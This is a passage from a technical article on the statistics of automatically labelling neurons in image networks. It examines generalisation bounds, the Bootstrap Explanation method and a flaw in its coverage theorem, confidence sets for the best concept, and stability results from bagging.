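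The best protection is a long list of concepts, fixed in advance. In the worked example, a million concepts would raise the $r$ of accuracy only from 0.010 to 0.013. In principle, the list could even contain every description of up to ten words from a vocabulary of 20,000. There are about $20{,}000^{10}$ of these, and the logarithm of that number is only 99. The $r$ of accuracy would then be 0.032, provided that a fixed procedure decides whether each description fits an image. For recall on 50 images, however, the same list gives an $r$ of about 1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

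A failure probability of 0.05 applies to one neuron. The second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, so the guarantee could fail for about a hundred of them without contradicting the theorem. Covering the whole layer at once requires also dividing $\delta$ by the number of neurons, which in the example raises $r$ for accuracy to 0.014 and $r$ for recall from 0.33 to 0.43.

Fresh images solve most of these problems together. The user can split the probing set in half, make every choice on the first half (the threshold, additions to the list and the label), and then measure the label on the second half. Since only one concept is tested there, the bound needs no correction for searching the list, and $\ln(2/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2|C|/\delta)$. With about 25 concept images in the second half, the $r$ of recall is 0.27, which is better than the 0.33 from all 50 images with the search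 included. The user loses the comparison in Corollary 3.2, so the test shows how well the label fits, but not whether another concept in the list would fit better.

### Errors in the concept

If the user takes "bus" to mean actual buses, the annotator's or model's mistakes in $c(x)$ add error beyond $r$, and using more images doesn't reduce it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) notes that the human labels in ImageNet, a standard image collection, contain some errors and ambiguity.

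If the annotation is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs, measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by at most $e$. The error in recall can be much larger when the concept is rare. In the worked example, suppose the annotator finds all 50 real cases but also wrongly marks 0.1% of the other images. This adds 50 false cases, and the neuron is unlikely to fire on most of these, so measured recall falls from 0.90 to below 0.50. To account for such errors, people can check a random sample of images for each concept that matters, including images annotated as not containing it, and include the resulting estimate of $e$ in the reported uncertainty.

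Most of the rates above require a concept to be either present or absent, so using CLIP's concept scores means choosing a cut-off, and each cut-off defines a somewhat different concept. The original CLIP-Dissect method uses no cut-off and can succeed where these bounds don't apply. Oikarinen and Weng found that, even when the probing images included no birds or dogs, it gave the exact species for 22 of 59 bird neurons and the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons. Correct annotations for those species and breeds would have marked every image as "absent", leaving recall and AUROC undefined and giving the right label an IoU of zero.

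### CLIP-Dissect has no rate of its own

The table of rates does not include SoftWPMI, CLIP-Dissect's default score. Yan and colleagues say that closed-form rates are hard to derive for several metrics that use continuous values, including WPMI. They instead measure the errors of these metrics by experiment, and find that most shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

In the version that Yan and colleagues test, the score averages $\log c(x)$ over the images on which the neuron fires. If $c(x)$ is close to zero on one of them, its logarithm is so negative that this single image can lower the average by an almost unlimited amount. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply here because it requires values in a bounded range. A simple fix is to set a floor, for example by replacing every $c(x)$ below 0.001 with 0.001. The logarithm then lies between −6.9 and 0, and the average has an $r$ that is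 6.9 times the rate for precision. The penalty for common words still needs a separate bound.

The original SoftWPMI has a deeper problem because it uses the 100 most activating images whatever the size of the dataset. As the dataset grows, the score describes a narrower and more extreme part of the neuron's behaviour, so it has no fixed $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ to converge to. A version that averages over a fixed percentage of images would have a fixed limit.

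This affects an experiment that Yan and colleagues use to support the theorem. They ran CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 probing images and showed neurons whose labels changed with the number of images. One neuron received "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles". They conclude that more data gives more accurate labels. But if they kept the default of scoring each neuron on 100 images, every neuron in the smallest run was scored on the whole dataset, with almost equal weights. The score then hardly depends on the neuron, so a bad label in that run is weak evidence of sampling error.

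Even without a theorem about SoftWPMI, users of CLIP-Dissect can take a label it produces and measure that label's AUROC or recall on fresh images, using a concept annotation they trust.

### The best concept may still be a poor one

Corollary 3.2 only compares concepts within $C$, so a label can be within $2r$ of the best and still be nearly worthless. The lower bound from Theorem 3.1, which is the measured score minus $r_{\hat c}$, is more useful here. If it falls below a minimum set in advance, no label should be reported. Oikarinen and colleagues found that many metrics fail basic sanity checks, so the minimum should be set for a metric that distinguishes good labels from bad ones.

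Even a high lower bound on similarity applies only to the neuron as the metric represents it, and four of the five metrics represent it only as firing or not firing at one threshold. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that the highest activations account for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Inputs that activate a neuron less strongly are often very different from the top images and can't be reliably predicted from them. A tight bound for the top 5% of activations therefore gives no information about the other 95%.

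Oikarinen and Weng propose describing each neuron by a weighted sum of concepts. Such sums could cover more of a neuron's range, but real-valued weights allow infinitely many of them, so the union bound over $C$ no longer works. Rounding the weights to a few fixed levels and limiting the number of concepts in a sum would make the number of possible sums finite. A sum of up to five Broden concepts, each with one of ten weights, adds about 40 to the logarithm in the numerator. For a metric with Hoeffding's rate, reaching the same $r$ would take roughly five times as many images as for a single concept.

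## Bootstrap ensembles and sets of candidate labels

Generalisation bounds require a formula for the convergence rate, and CLIP-Dissect's score has none. The bounds also cover only the top-scoring label, although another label with a similar score may describe the neuron just as well. Yan and colleagues address both problems with a procedure that works with any labelling method. It runs the method many times on altered copies of the probing dataset, counts the resulting labels, and reports a set of them.

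### Resampling the probing images

The altered copies come from the bootstrap, a standard statistical way to estimate how much a result would vary from sample to sample. Ideally, researchers would draw many new probing datasets from the original source and see how often the label changed. Usually they have only one dataset, so they use it in place of the source. To make one bootstrap resample, they draw an image from the dataset at random, put it back, and repeat until they have drawn $n$ images. Some images appear more than once, and each image has a probability of $(1-1/n)^n \approx 0.37$ of not appearing.

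Resampling substantially changes the evidence for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images contain a heron, a resample usually contains between 36 and 64 heron images, counting repeats, but only about 32 distinct ones. CLIP-Dissect scores a neuron on its 100 most activating images, so each run uses only about 63 distinct images to score it, and the most activating image is missing from 37% of the runs. Resampling whole images also suits Network Dissection, since the pixels within an image aren't independent.

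In 1996 the statistician Leo Breiman proposed bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", which trains a separate model on each resample and combines their predictions by averaging or majority vote. *Analyzing Bagging* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) traces the instability of many statistical procedures to hard decisions, such as whether to keep a variable after a test, and shows that bagging smooths these decisions. Choosing the concept with the highest score is also a hard decision. If "bus" and "coach" have equal scores, one more image can change the label, but it changes the share of resamples that give "bus" only slightly.

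### The algorithm

Yan and colleagues call their procedure Bootstrap Explanation (BE). The user supplies a neuron, a concept set $C$, a probing dataset and a labelling method, and chooses the number of runs $K$ and a threshold $t$.

1. Draw $K$ resamples from the probing dataset, each with $n$ images.
2. Run the labelling method on each resample and record the winning concept, $\hat c_i$.
3. Count how many runs each concept won.
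4. Sort the concepts by this count, with the most frequent first.
5. Start with an empty set $S$ and add concepts in that order until those in $S$ account for at least $t$ runs.

The result is a concept prediction set. In their experiments on ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues use $K=100$ and $t=95$. With these settings, a neuron might give the following (invented) tally:

| Concept | Runs won | Running total | In $S$? |
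|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 61 | 61 | yes |
| coach | 23 | 84 | yes |
| minibus | 8 | 92 | yes |
| street | 5 | 97 | yes |
| tram | 3 | 100 | no |

After three concepts the total is 92, still below 95, so BE adds "street" and stops at 97. $k(S)$ denotes the number of runs the set $S$ accounts for, here 97.

The threshold of 95 refers to runs, and doesn't mean that the set has a 95% probability of containing the right concept. That probability is called coverage, and we need a theorem to get from the threshold to coverage.

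Each run should repeat the entire labelling method. For Network Dissection, this includes setting the activation threshold, because reusing the threshold from the full dataset would hide one source of variation.

A hundred runs take much less than a hundred times the original computation, because most of CLIP-Dissect's work is passing the images through CLIP and the network under study, which it does only once. Each run then looks up the stored results for its images and recalculates the similarities. Yan and colleagues timed this on ConvNeXt-base, a more recent convolutional network than ResNet-50. With the 1,198 Broden concepts, the shared computation took 211.7 seconds and the hundred runs took 64.7, so BE added about 30% to the running time. It also used about 15% more memory. With 20,000 English words, the runs took 348.7 seconds, more than the 277.6 seconds of shared computation. Yan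 and colleagues attribute this to CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI score, which is much slower to calculate for a long list.

### The coverage theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 4.1 of Yan and colleagues gives a lower bound on the probability that $S$ contains the "desired concept" $c^*$. It makes two assumptions:

1. $c^*$ is in the concept set $C$.
2. $c^*$ leads every other concept in $C$ by a margin $\Delta > 0$ in true similarity: $\mathrm{sim}(f,c^*) \ge \mathrm{sim}(f,c) + \Delta$.

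The second assumption makes $c^*$ simply the concept with the highest true similarity, whether or not a person would consider it a good description.

The theorem also uses a single-run error probability $p$, which comes from the generalisation bound. If every measured similarity is within $\Delta/2$ of its true value, no other concept can overtake $c^*$. So Yan and colleagues set the convergence rate equal to half the margin,

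$$r\Bigl(f, D_{\text{probe}}, \tfrac{p}{|C|}\Bigr) = \frac{\Delta}{2},$$

and solve for $p$. The label found on one fresh probing dataset is then $c^*$ with probability at least $1-p$. For accuracy, the solution is

$$p = 2|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}.$$

The margin enters as a square inside an exponential, so small changes have huge effects. With 50,000 images and 1,198 concepts:

| Margin $\Delta$ in accuracy | Bound $p$ on the error of one run |
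|---|---|
| 0.01 | 197 |
| 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.03 | 0.0000004 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so a margin of 0.01 gives no guarantee. The bound becomes informative at a margin of about 0.018 and gives near certainty at 0.03.

Real margins in accuracy are often too small for the bound to be useful. In the earlier bus example, the label "unicorn", which fits none of the images, has an accuracy only 0.02 below that of "bus". If the list contains such a word, the margin for that neuron is at most 0.02, and $p$ is at least 0.11 even with 50,000 images. The bound cannot separate the 50-image concepts in the earlier worked example, whose accuracies differ by at most 0.002.

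Other metrics spread the concepts out more, but they also have larger errors. For precision, if the neuron fires on 2,500 images, $p$ falls below 1 only when the margin exceeds 0.079. For recall, if each concept has 50 images, the margin has to exceed 0.56.

Users don't know $\Delta$ either. They can observe only the measured lead, which chance may have inflated. If the measured lead is more than $2r$, the winner has the highest true similarity, except with the stated failure probability. In the accuracy example, this requires a lead of 0.021. But a user with such a lead already knows which concept is best and doesn't need a set of candidates.

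### Two printed formulas and a corrected one

The theorem next has to combine $K$ runs. In the main text, Yan and colleagues state that

$$\mathbb{P}(c^*\in S)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=0}^{K-k(S)-1}\binom{K}{i}p^i(1-p)^{K-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that at most $K-k(S)-1$ of $K$ independent runs give a wrong label. This can't be the intended bound, because it falls as the set grows, while adding labels to a set can't make it less likely to contain $c^*$. In the tally above, with $p = 0.11$ and $t=80$, BE would have stopped at "bus" and "coach", with $k(S)=84$, and the formula would give a guaranteed coverage of about 92%. With $t=95$, the set also includes "minibus" and "street", and the guarantee drops below 0.1%. With $t=100$, the set would include every label that came up, and the guarantee would be zero.

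The proof in the appendix ends with a different formula, in which $p$ and $1-p$ have changed places:

$$\mathbb{P}(c^*\in S)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=0}^{K-k(S)-1}\binom{K}{i}(1-p)^i p^{K-i}.$$

This is the probability that more than $k(S)$ runs are wrong. It also falls as the set grows, and it approaches zero as $p$ does, so the most accurate labelling methods would get the weakest guarantee.

The slip occurs one step earlier in the proof. To get a lower bound on the probability that at least $t$ runs give $c^*$, Yan and colleagues should add the probabilities of $t, t+1, \dots, K$ correct runs, but they add those of $0, 1, \dots, t$. An index in the next line is also wrong.

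The basic idea does lead to a sensible bound, though not one that appears in the paper. We assume for now that the runs are independent and each is wrong with probability at most $p$.

1. Let $W$ be the number of runs that give a label other than $c^*$.
2. If $c^*$ is not in $S$, all $k(S)$ runs accounted for by $S$ gave some other label, so $W \ge k(S)$.
3. BE stops only when $k(S) \ge t$, so $W \ge t$.
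4. The probability of this is at most the probability that a binomial variable with $K$ trials and error probability $p$ reaches $t$.

Therefore

$$\mathbb{P}(c^*\in S)\;\ge\;\mathbb{P}\bigl[\mathrm{Binomial}(K,p)\le t-1\bigr].$$

This bound rises with $t$, as it should, and the user fixes $t$ in advance. Both printed formulas instead use $k(S)$, which depends on how the runs turn out and so can't properly appear in a statement about the probability of those outcomes.

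When the threshold $t$ is below half the runs, the sorting in step 4 of the algorithm improves the bound. If $c^*$ is missing from $S$, some concept in $S$ won at least as many runs as $c^*$ did, so at least half of all runs were wrong. The bound can then use $K/2$ in place of $t$.

With $K=100$ and $t=95$, the corrected bound puts the probability of leaving out $c^*$ below $10^{-80}$ if $p$ is 0.11, and at about $6\times10^{-23}$ if each run is as likely to be wrong as right. Even if 90% of runs are wrong, the set contains $c^*$ at least 94% of the time, because a concept that is chosen in a tenth of the runs is usually included in a set that covers 95% of them.

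These figures should make us suspicious, because a user could get arbitrarily close to certainty by raising $K$ and keeping the ratio of $t$ to $K$ fixed, without collecting any new images.

### The runs share the accidents of one dataset

The mistake is assuming that the runs are independent. Yan and colleagues derive $p$ for a dataset newly drawn from the source, but BE draws all its resamples from the same probing dataset. If that dataset happens to favour the wrong concept, nearly all the resamples will too.

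For example, suppose that the metric is accuracy and that "bus" and "coach" score far above all other concepts, with "bus" slightly ahead. Suppose also that the winner depends on about 400 of the 50,000 probing images, where one of the two labels agrees with the neuron and the other doesn't. Because the concepts are almost tied, each of these images is like the toss of a fair coin, and the lead of "bus" over "coach" varies from one probing dataset to another with a standard deviation of about 20 images.

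In about 5% of probing datasets, "coach" will therefore lead by 33 images or more by chance. Suppose a user has one of these datasets, with 217 images favouring "coach" and 183 favouring "bus". Across resamples of this dataset, the lead of "coach" averages 34 images, again with a standard deviation of 20. "Bus" wins only when the lead falls more than 1.7 standard deviations below that average, which happens in about 4.5% of resamples. "Coach" wins the rest, which is typically enough to reach the threshold, so BE stops before it adds "bus".

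In this idealised case, the share of resamples won by "coach" is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 across probing datasets. The number of runs it wins out of 100 is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. BE leaves out the right concept when "coach" wins at least 95 runs, which has a probability of 6/101, or about 5.9%. This failure rate falls towards 5% as $K$ increases. With a fresh dataset for each of the 100 runs, it would be $6\times10^{-23}$.

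An error of 5% or 6% is close to what many users would expect from a threshold of 95%. With two concepts, BE behaves roughly like a standard one-sided test at the 5% level, and the error is smaller if "bus" has a larger true margin. But this holds only when there are just two serious candidates. Suppose ten concepts are nearly tied and their scores have independent errors of equal size. In a typical probing dataset, the few that happen to be ahead win most of the resamples, and those that happen to be behind win hardly any. By a rough calculation, the right concept is left out with a probability of more than a third. With fresh datasets instead of resamples, each concept would win about ten runs in a hundred, and that probability would be below 6%.

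Statisticians face the same problem when they rank hospitals, schools and political parties by noisy scores. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, show that the standard bootstrap generally isn't consistent for ranks, which means its estimate of the uncertainty doesn't approach the truth even as the data grow. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap methods for ranks because their intervals have the wrong coverage when items are tied or nearly tied. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, confirm the failure for near ties in simulations based on an Australian election survey, and build confidence sets from pairwise tests instead.

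Bazylik and colleagues also warn that bootstrap methods implicitly rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when the true share of a category is close to zero. A similar problem arises for neuron labels when a concept has very few images. Suppose a concept appears in ten images, the minimum in Broden, and the neuron fires on all ten, so its measured recall is 1. Every resample that contains any of these images also gives a recall of 1. The concept therefore beats rivals whose measured recall is below 1 in practically every run, and BE returns it as the only label. But a neuron that fires on just 80% of such images would fire on all ten about 11% of the time. If the list contains many concepts this rare, at least one of them is quite likely to get a perfect score by luck, and practically every run will select it.

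### What can still be proved

Part of the theorem survives if we account for both sources of error. A score measured on a resample differs from the true similarity because the probing dataset differs from the source and because the resample differs from the probing dataset. For accuracy, Hoeffding's argument applies to each step in turn. The two errors have variances of about the same size, so the exponent in the bound is halved:

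$$p' = 2|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/4}.$$

At a margin of 0.03, this raises the error probability of a single run from 0.0000004 to 0.03, and at a margin of 0.02 it makes the bound useless.

Independence isn't necessary for the rest. On average, at most $Kp'$ of the runs are wrong. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least $t$ are wrong is at most this average divided by $t$, whatever the relation between the runs. So

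$$\mathbb{P}(c^*\in S)\;\ge\;1-\frac{K}{t}\,p'.$$

With 100 runs, a threshold of 95 and a margin of 0.03, BE's set contains the right concept with probability at least 0.967.

This guarantee for BE is valid, but it has no practical use. At the same margin, the single label found on the original dataset is wrong with a probability of only 0.0000004. Ordinary labelling already has a better bound whenever the margin is large enough for BE's bound to be useful. A set of candidates would help most when the margin is small, but the theory doesn't guarantee its coverage there.

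Users could make the runs independent by splitting the probing dataset into separate blocks and labelling each block once. Ten blocks of 5,000 images would give $p\approx0.30$ per block for accuracy at a margin of 0.06. With $t=9$, the corrected binomial bound then puts the coverage above 99.9%. The bound is valid here, but it has the same defect. At that margin, the label from all 50,000 images would be wrong with a probability of only about $2\times10^{-36}$.

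In their published experiments, Yan and colleagues report how often labels recur across runs and how many labels a set needs, but they don't measure how often the sets contain a concept known to be right. They could do this with the simulation they use to test their generalisation bound, in which they generate 1,000 artificial concepts with known true similarities. They would only need to run BE repeatedly on such data and count how often the set contained the best concept.

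Yan and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or reply on these points. The preprint's submission record lists only the first version, and they still claim "guaranteed coverage probability" on their project page.

### Reading the shares as an approximate measure

Even without the coverage guarantee, BE can find fragile labels with little compute. If "bus" wins 40% of the runs and "coach" wins 35%, the choice between them depends on which images are sampled, and a user who sees only "bus" won't know that "coach" won almost as often.

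When two concepts win nearly all the runs, the leader's share indicates the size of its lead. A concept that wins 84% of runs has a measured lead of about one standard error, and one that wins 95% has a lead of about 1.6. A 95% share therefore roughly meets the standard that researchers in many fields apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. Here the two leading concepts were found by searching through thousands, so the same lead is weaker evidence.

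A share of 95% means a probability below 95% that a new probing dataset from the same source would give the same label, because the new dataset has its own sampling error in addition to that of the old one. The difference between the leads in the two datasets has a standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times as large as the error in either. A share of 95% corresponds to a lead of 1.64 standard errors, which becomes 1.16 after division by $\sqrt2$. If all sizes of lead were equally plausible beforehand, the probability of getting the same label again is about 88%. For a share of 84%, it is about 76%. More runs don't remove this extra error. They only reduce the noise in the shares, which with 100 runs is about two percentage points for a share of 95%.

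For nearly tied concepts, Hall and Miller recommend the "$m$-out-of-$n$" bootstrap, in which each resample has $m$ images, fewer than the full $n$. If $m$ is a tenth of $n$, resampling adds variation about three times as large as the error in the original dataset. A concept's chance lead in that dataset then matters much less, so tied concepts win similar numbers of runs and the set is less likely to leave one out. But the sets become larger, and a concept with 50 images has only about five in each resample. The user also has to choose $m$, and Hall and Miller suggest a procedure for tuning it.

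Earlier work also proved that bagging, which averages an algorithm's output over resamples, makes the output insensitive to the deletion of small amounts of data. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, 2026) recounts this result and extends it to other kinds of change in the data. In BE the averaged outputs are the shares, so we can expect deleting a few images to have little effect on them. However, an insensitive result can still be wrong, and the theorem does not guarantee coverage.

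Even this limited stability doesn't carry over to the set, because the threshold $t$ is itself a hard cutoff. In the tally above, the set includes "street" because the first three concepts account for 92 runs, but it would have left "street" out if they had accounted for 95. Reporting the shares along with the set preserves more information.

All of these readings concern stability under resampling, not under a change of dataset.

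### Neurons with no single right label

Polysemantic neurons can violate the margin assumption in language models as well as image networks. *NeuronScope* (2026), which proposes a method for explaining neurons in language models, notes that many of these neurons activate on several distinct patterns.

If apples and sports pitches are equally common in the source, the earlier neuron that fires only on these two has the same true IoU with "apple" as with "sports pitch". The margin is then zero, and there is no single $c^*$ for the set to contain. BE will often return both labels, which is sensible. But by the calculation for two tied concepts, "apple" wins at least 95 of 100 runs in about 6% of probing datasets, and "sports pitch" does so in another 6%. In roughly one dataset in eight, the user therefore gets only one of the two labels, with apparently strong support.

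A moderate imbalance makes this the normal outcome. Suppose the neuron fires on 60 apples and 40 pitches, so the measured IoU is 0.6 for "apple" and 0.4 for "sports pitch". A resample would have to make up a lead of 20 images, or two standard deviations, to reverse the order. "Apple" therefore scores higher in about 98% of the runs, and BE will usually return it alone. The label is stable under resampling, and if the true similarities resemble the measured ones, it is also the correct $c^*$. But it doesn't tell the user that the neuron also fires on pitches, which make up 40% of the images that activate it.

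When BE returns two labels, the user can't tell why from the set alone. The set {"apple", "sports pitch"} means that the neuron responds to two things, while {"bus", "coach"} may mean that it responds to one thing with two names. It is also possible that only one label is right and there is too little data to show which. To tell these cases apart, the user can look at the firing images that each label covers. Two names for one thing cover mostly the same images, whereas labels for the two concepts of a polysemantic neuron cover different ones. If neither label covers most of the firing images, the neuron may need a description that isn't in $C$. In that case, the theorem's first assumption fails in practice, even though some concept in $C$ will always have the highest score.

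## Other proofs and statistical tests for labels

BE's sets have no useful coverage guarantee when concepts are nearly tied, which is when users most need one. Other methods have guarantees that hold, but each supports a different claim about a label. INVERT tests whether a label fits better than chance, while a confidence set is meant to contain the best concept. Other proofs cover small edits to the data or the search for the highest-scoring formula.

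### Does the label beat chance?

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) proposed INVERT, a labelling method with a built-in significance test. It gives a neuron the concept with the highest AUROC. AUROC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, which compares two groups by rank, so every label comes with a p-value. The p-value is the probability of an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 if the neuron's activations had the same distribution on images with and without the concept. The test assumes that the images are independent.

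In one demonstration, Bykov and colleagues used INVERT to label a neuron in a vision transformer, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. All of INVERT's labels had p-values below 0.005, while a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35.

Those small p-values are much weaker evidence than they seem, because INVERT picked each label from 1,473 concepts (ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories). Even if a neuron's activations were unrelated to all of them, the top label would pass at that level more than 90% of the time.

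The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of candidates and rests on the same union bound as Theorem 3.1. Bykov and colleagues don't mention any such correction. For a concept present in 50 of the 50,000 images, it would raise the required AUROC as follows (at an overall level of 0.05, using the normal approximation):

| Candidates | Number | AUROC needed |
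|---|---|---|
| One concept chosen in advance | 1 | 0.58 |
| INVERT's single concepts | 1,473 | 0.67 |
| Formulas of three concepts | about 100 billion | about 0.8 |

The last row matters because INVERT can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "dog OR llama". It searches for formulas with beam search, which extends only the few best formulas of each length. Because the data determine which formulas it extends, the correction has to count all the formulas it could have reached, not just those it scored.

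Many INVERT labels would probably survive the correction. On models trained to recognise scenes, Bykov and colleagues report an average AUROC of about 0.9 for single concepts. For formulas of two concepts, the average is above 0.99, which is suspiciously high. In one layer of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, these formulas have an average AUROC of 0.997 but an average IoU of only 0.002, probably because many of them apply to very few images. In a densely annotated collection, some combination of concepts may hold for the neuron's top image and no other. Its AUROC is then 1, and with 50,000 images its p-value is 0.00004, even though every neuron has a top image that such a formula could match. With the correction for 100 billion formulas, a formula would have to cover at least three images to pass, even if they were the three that activated the neuron most. Bykov and colleagues recognise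 the problem of narrow formulas and let users set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover.

A permutation test can replace the Bonferroni correction and is often less strict, because it accounts for overlap between concepts. The user shuffles the neuron's activations among the images, reruns the whole search and records the best result, and does this 999 times. If the real label beats all 999 results, its p-value is 0.001, which already corrects for searching over many concepts. Comparing concepts by their individual p-values rather than their AUROCs keeps rare concepts from dominating. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, the same shuffles can be reused for every neuron in the layer, except where activations are tied.

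A user who tests thousands of neurons also has to correct for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995, limits the expected share of false positives among the labels that pass.

Even a properly corrected test only rules out chance. If a concept appears in half of the 50,000 images, an AUROC of 0.511 is enough to pass a test corrected for 1,473 concepts. A neuron that responds to buses will also pass the test for "street", "vehicle" and "traffic light", because these often appear in the same images as buses.

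Bykov and colleagues used INVERT to label one ResNet18 neuron "African chameleon", and the label was statistically significant. They then added 100 images with artificial watermarks, half of them in Chinese, and a new concept for each of the two kinds of watermark. The neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. The test had correctly detected a relationship between the neuron's activations and the chameleon images, but the concept set didn't yet include the best description.

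### A confidence set for the best concept

Choosing between labels requires comparing them with each other rather than with chance. Statisticians have developed methods that do this and correct for the search over many candidates. These methods return a set of candidates that contains the best one with a stated probability.

Suppose a user has 5,000 images and three candidate labels, "bus", "coach" and "street", and scores them by accuracy. An image helps decide between two labels only if one of them agrees with the neuron on it and the other doesn't. With invented counts:

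| Leader and rival | Only the leader agrees | Only the rival agrees | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| bus, coach | 60 | 45 | 0.09 |
| bus, street | 150 | 100 | 0.001 |
| coach, street | 140 | 105 | 0.015 |

If two labels were equally good, each of these images would be like a fair coin toss. The p-value in the first row is therefore the probability of getting at least 60 heads in 105 tosses.

The user now checks, for each concept, whether any rival is clearly better. Each concept has two rivals, so the user tests each comparison at the 2.5% level to keep the overall error at 5%.

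1. "Bus" stays, because neither rival is ahead of it.
2. "Coach" stays. "Bus" is ahead of it, but a p-value of 0.09 is not below 0.025.
3. "Street" goes, because "bus" beats it with a p-value of 0.001.

The confidence set is {"bus", "coach"}. Suppose "coach" is actually the best label. The procedure drops it only if "bus" or "street" beats it by luck, and each has at most a 2.5% chance of doing so. The set therefore contains the best concept with at least 95% probability. The proof assumes that the images are independent and that the firing threshold doesn't depend on them, but it doesn't require a minimum margin between concepts or independence between the comparisons. With ten nearly tied concepts, BE can leave out the best concept more than a third of the time, while this set leaves it out at most 5% of the time.

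The drawback is that each comparison must meet a stricter standard. With 1,198 concepts, a concept is ruled out only when another leads it by about 3.9 standard errors. With 20,000 words, the required lead is about 4.6. If the data can't distinguish between fifty synonyms, the user will get all fifty.

*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) describes a related procedure for comparing economic forecasts. It tests whether all candidates are equally good. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst candidate and tests the rest again, until it can no longer reject equality. In the example, "bus" has the largest lead, 3.2 standard errors over "street". This exceeds the cut-off of 2.4, which includes a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, so the procedure removes "street". "Bus" then leads "coach" by only 1.5 standard errors, below the cut-off of 1.96 for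 a single comparison, so the procedure stops and keeps "bus" and "coach", the same set as before.

Hansen and colleagues calculate their cut-offs by bootstrap. They shift the resampled differences to average zero and see how large a lead can arise by chance alone, whereas BE counts how often each candidate wins. Their method accounts for correlations between candidates and usually gives a lower cut-off than Bonferroni. The coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, so it's less reliable for concepts with few images.

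More recent work on "discrete argmin inference" aims to avoid the heavy correction for long lists. The name refers to the smallest error rather than the highest score, but the problem is the same. In 2025, Ilmun Kim and Aaditya Ramdas proposed splitting the data in two, using the first half to choose one strong rival for each concept and the second half to compare the concept with that rival alone. The best concept is then tested only once, so a level of 5% is enough however long the list. Halving the data makes the standard error larger, but the lead a rival needs is still only about 2.3 standard errors of the full dataset, compared with 3.9 under Bonferroni with 1,198 concepts. Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024), in *Winners with Confidence*, use every image both to choose rivals and to make comparisons. They divide the data into several parts and, in each part, compare each concept with a weighted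 mixture of rivals, using weights chosen from the other parts. Both methods allow ties, though their guarantees, too, are for large samples.

All these methods are easiest to apply when a label's score is an average over images, as accuracy is. For AUROC, the user needs a standard error for the difference between two AUROCs, which statistical packages provide. CLIP-Dissect's original SoftWPMI score is a worse fit because it has no fixed true value for the set to refer to.

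Like BE, a confidence set can also miss a neuron's second function, because with enough data it keeps only the better single label.

### Stability when one image is removed

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) showed in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* that bagging is insensitive to small deletions. Their result applies to any procedure with bounded output, whatever the data, so it covers the shares of runs in BE, at least when there are very many runs.

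Let $w_c$ be the share of resamples in which concept $c$ wins. If we delete image $i$ from the probing dataset and start again, the new share $w_c^{-i}$ is simply the share among the resamples that happened not to contain image $i$. If $p$ is the probability that a resample contains a given image, the difference is

$$w_c - w_c^{-i} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\mathbf 1[c\text{ wins}],\,\mathbf 1[i\text{ in resample}]\bigr)}{1-p}.$$

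An image can therefore have a large effect only if its presence is strongly correlated with the winner. But whether one image is in a resample is almost independent of whether another is, and the squared correlations of one variable with many independent ones add up to at most 1. Few images can then have strong correlations with the winner. Adding up over images and concepts gives, to a close approximation,

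$$\sum_i \sum_c \bigl(w_c-w_c^{-i}\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For the bootstrap, $p$ is about 0.63 and the right-hand side is about 1.72. We call an image influential if deleting it moves the whole list of shares by at least 0.1, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. At most 171 images can be influential, because $1.72/0.1^2 \approx 172$. This is about 0.3% of a dataset of 50,000 images.

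The bound is impressive for common concepts but much less so for rare ones. If a concept has only 50 images, all of them could be among the 171 exceptions, so each one could be influential without contradicting the theorem.

The shares are stable in this sense, but the label with the largest share can still change when two concepts are nearly tied. *Building a Stable Classifier with the Inflated Argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) addresses this by replacing the single label with a set of concepts. A concept is in the set if moving the shares by less than $\varepsilon$ could give it a lead of at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ over all the others.

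With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and shares of 0.48 for "bus", 0.45 for "coach" and 0.07 for "street", the required lead is about 0.07. The shares would have to move by 0.03 for "bus" to reach that lead and by 0.07 for "coach" to reach it, so both are in the set. "Street" would need a far larger move, so it is left out. When only two concepts are in contention, the runner-up joins the set if its share is within 0.07 of the leader's.

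Soloff and colleagues prove that if two lists of shares are less than $\varepsilon$ apart, the sets they give always have at least one concept in common. Together with the bound above, this means that deleting any single image, with at most 171 exceptions, leaves at least one of the reported labels in place. The guarantee covers deleting one image at a time, not drawing a new sample of 50,000.

### Finding the highest-scoring formula

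So far, we have assumed that the user can score every candidate label, which is impractical when labels can be formulas such as "(cat OR car) AND white". In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection to such formulas, which they called compositional explanations, and used beam search to find them. Beam search can miss the best formula, for example when a combination scores well but its parts score badly on their own.

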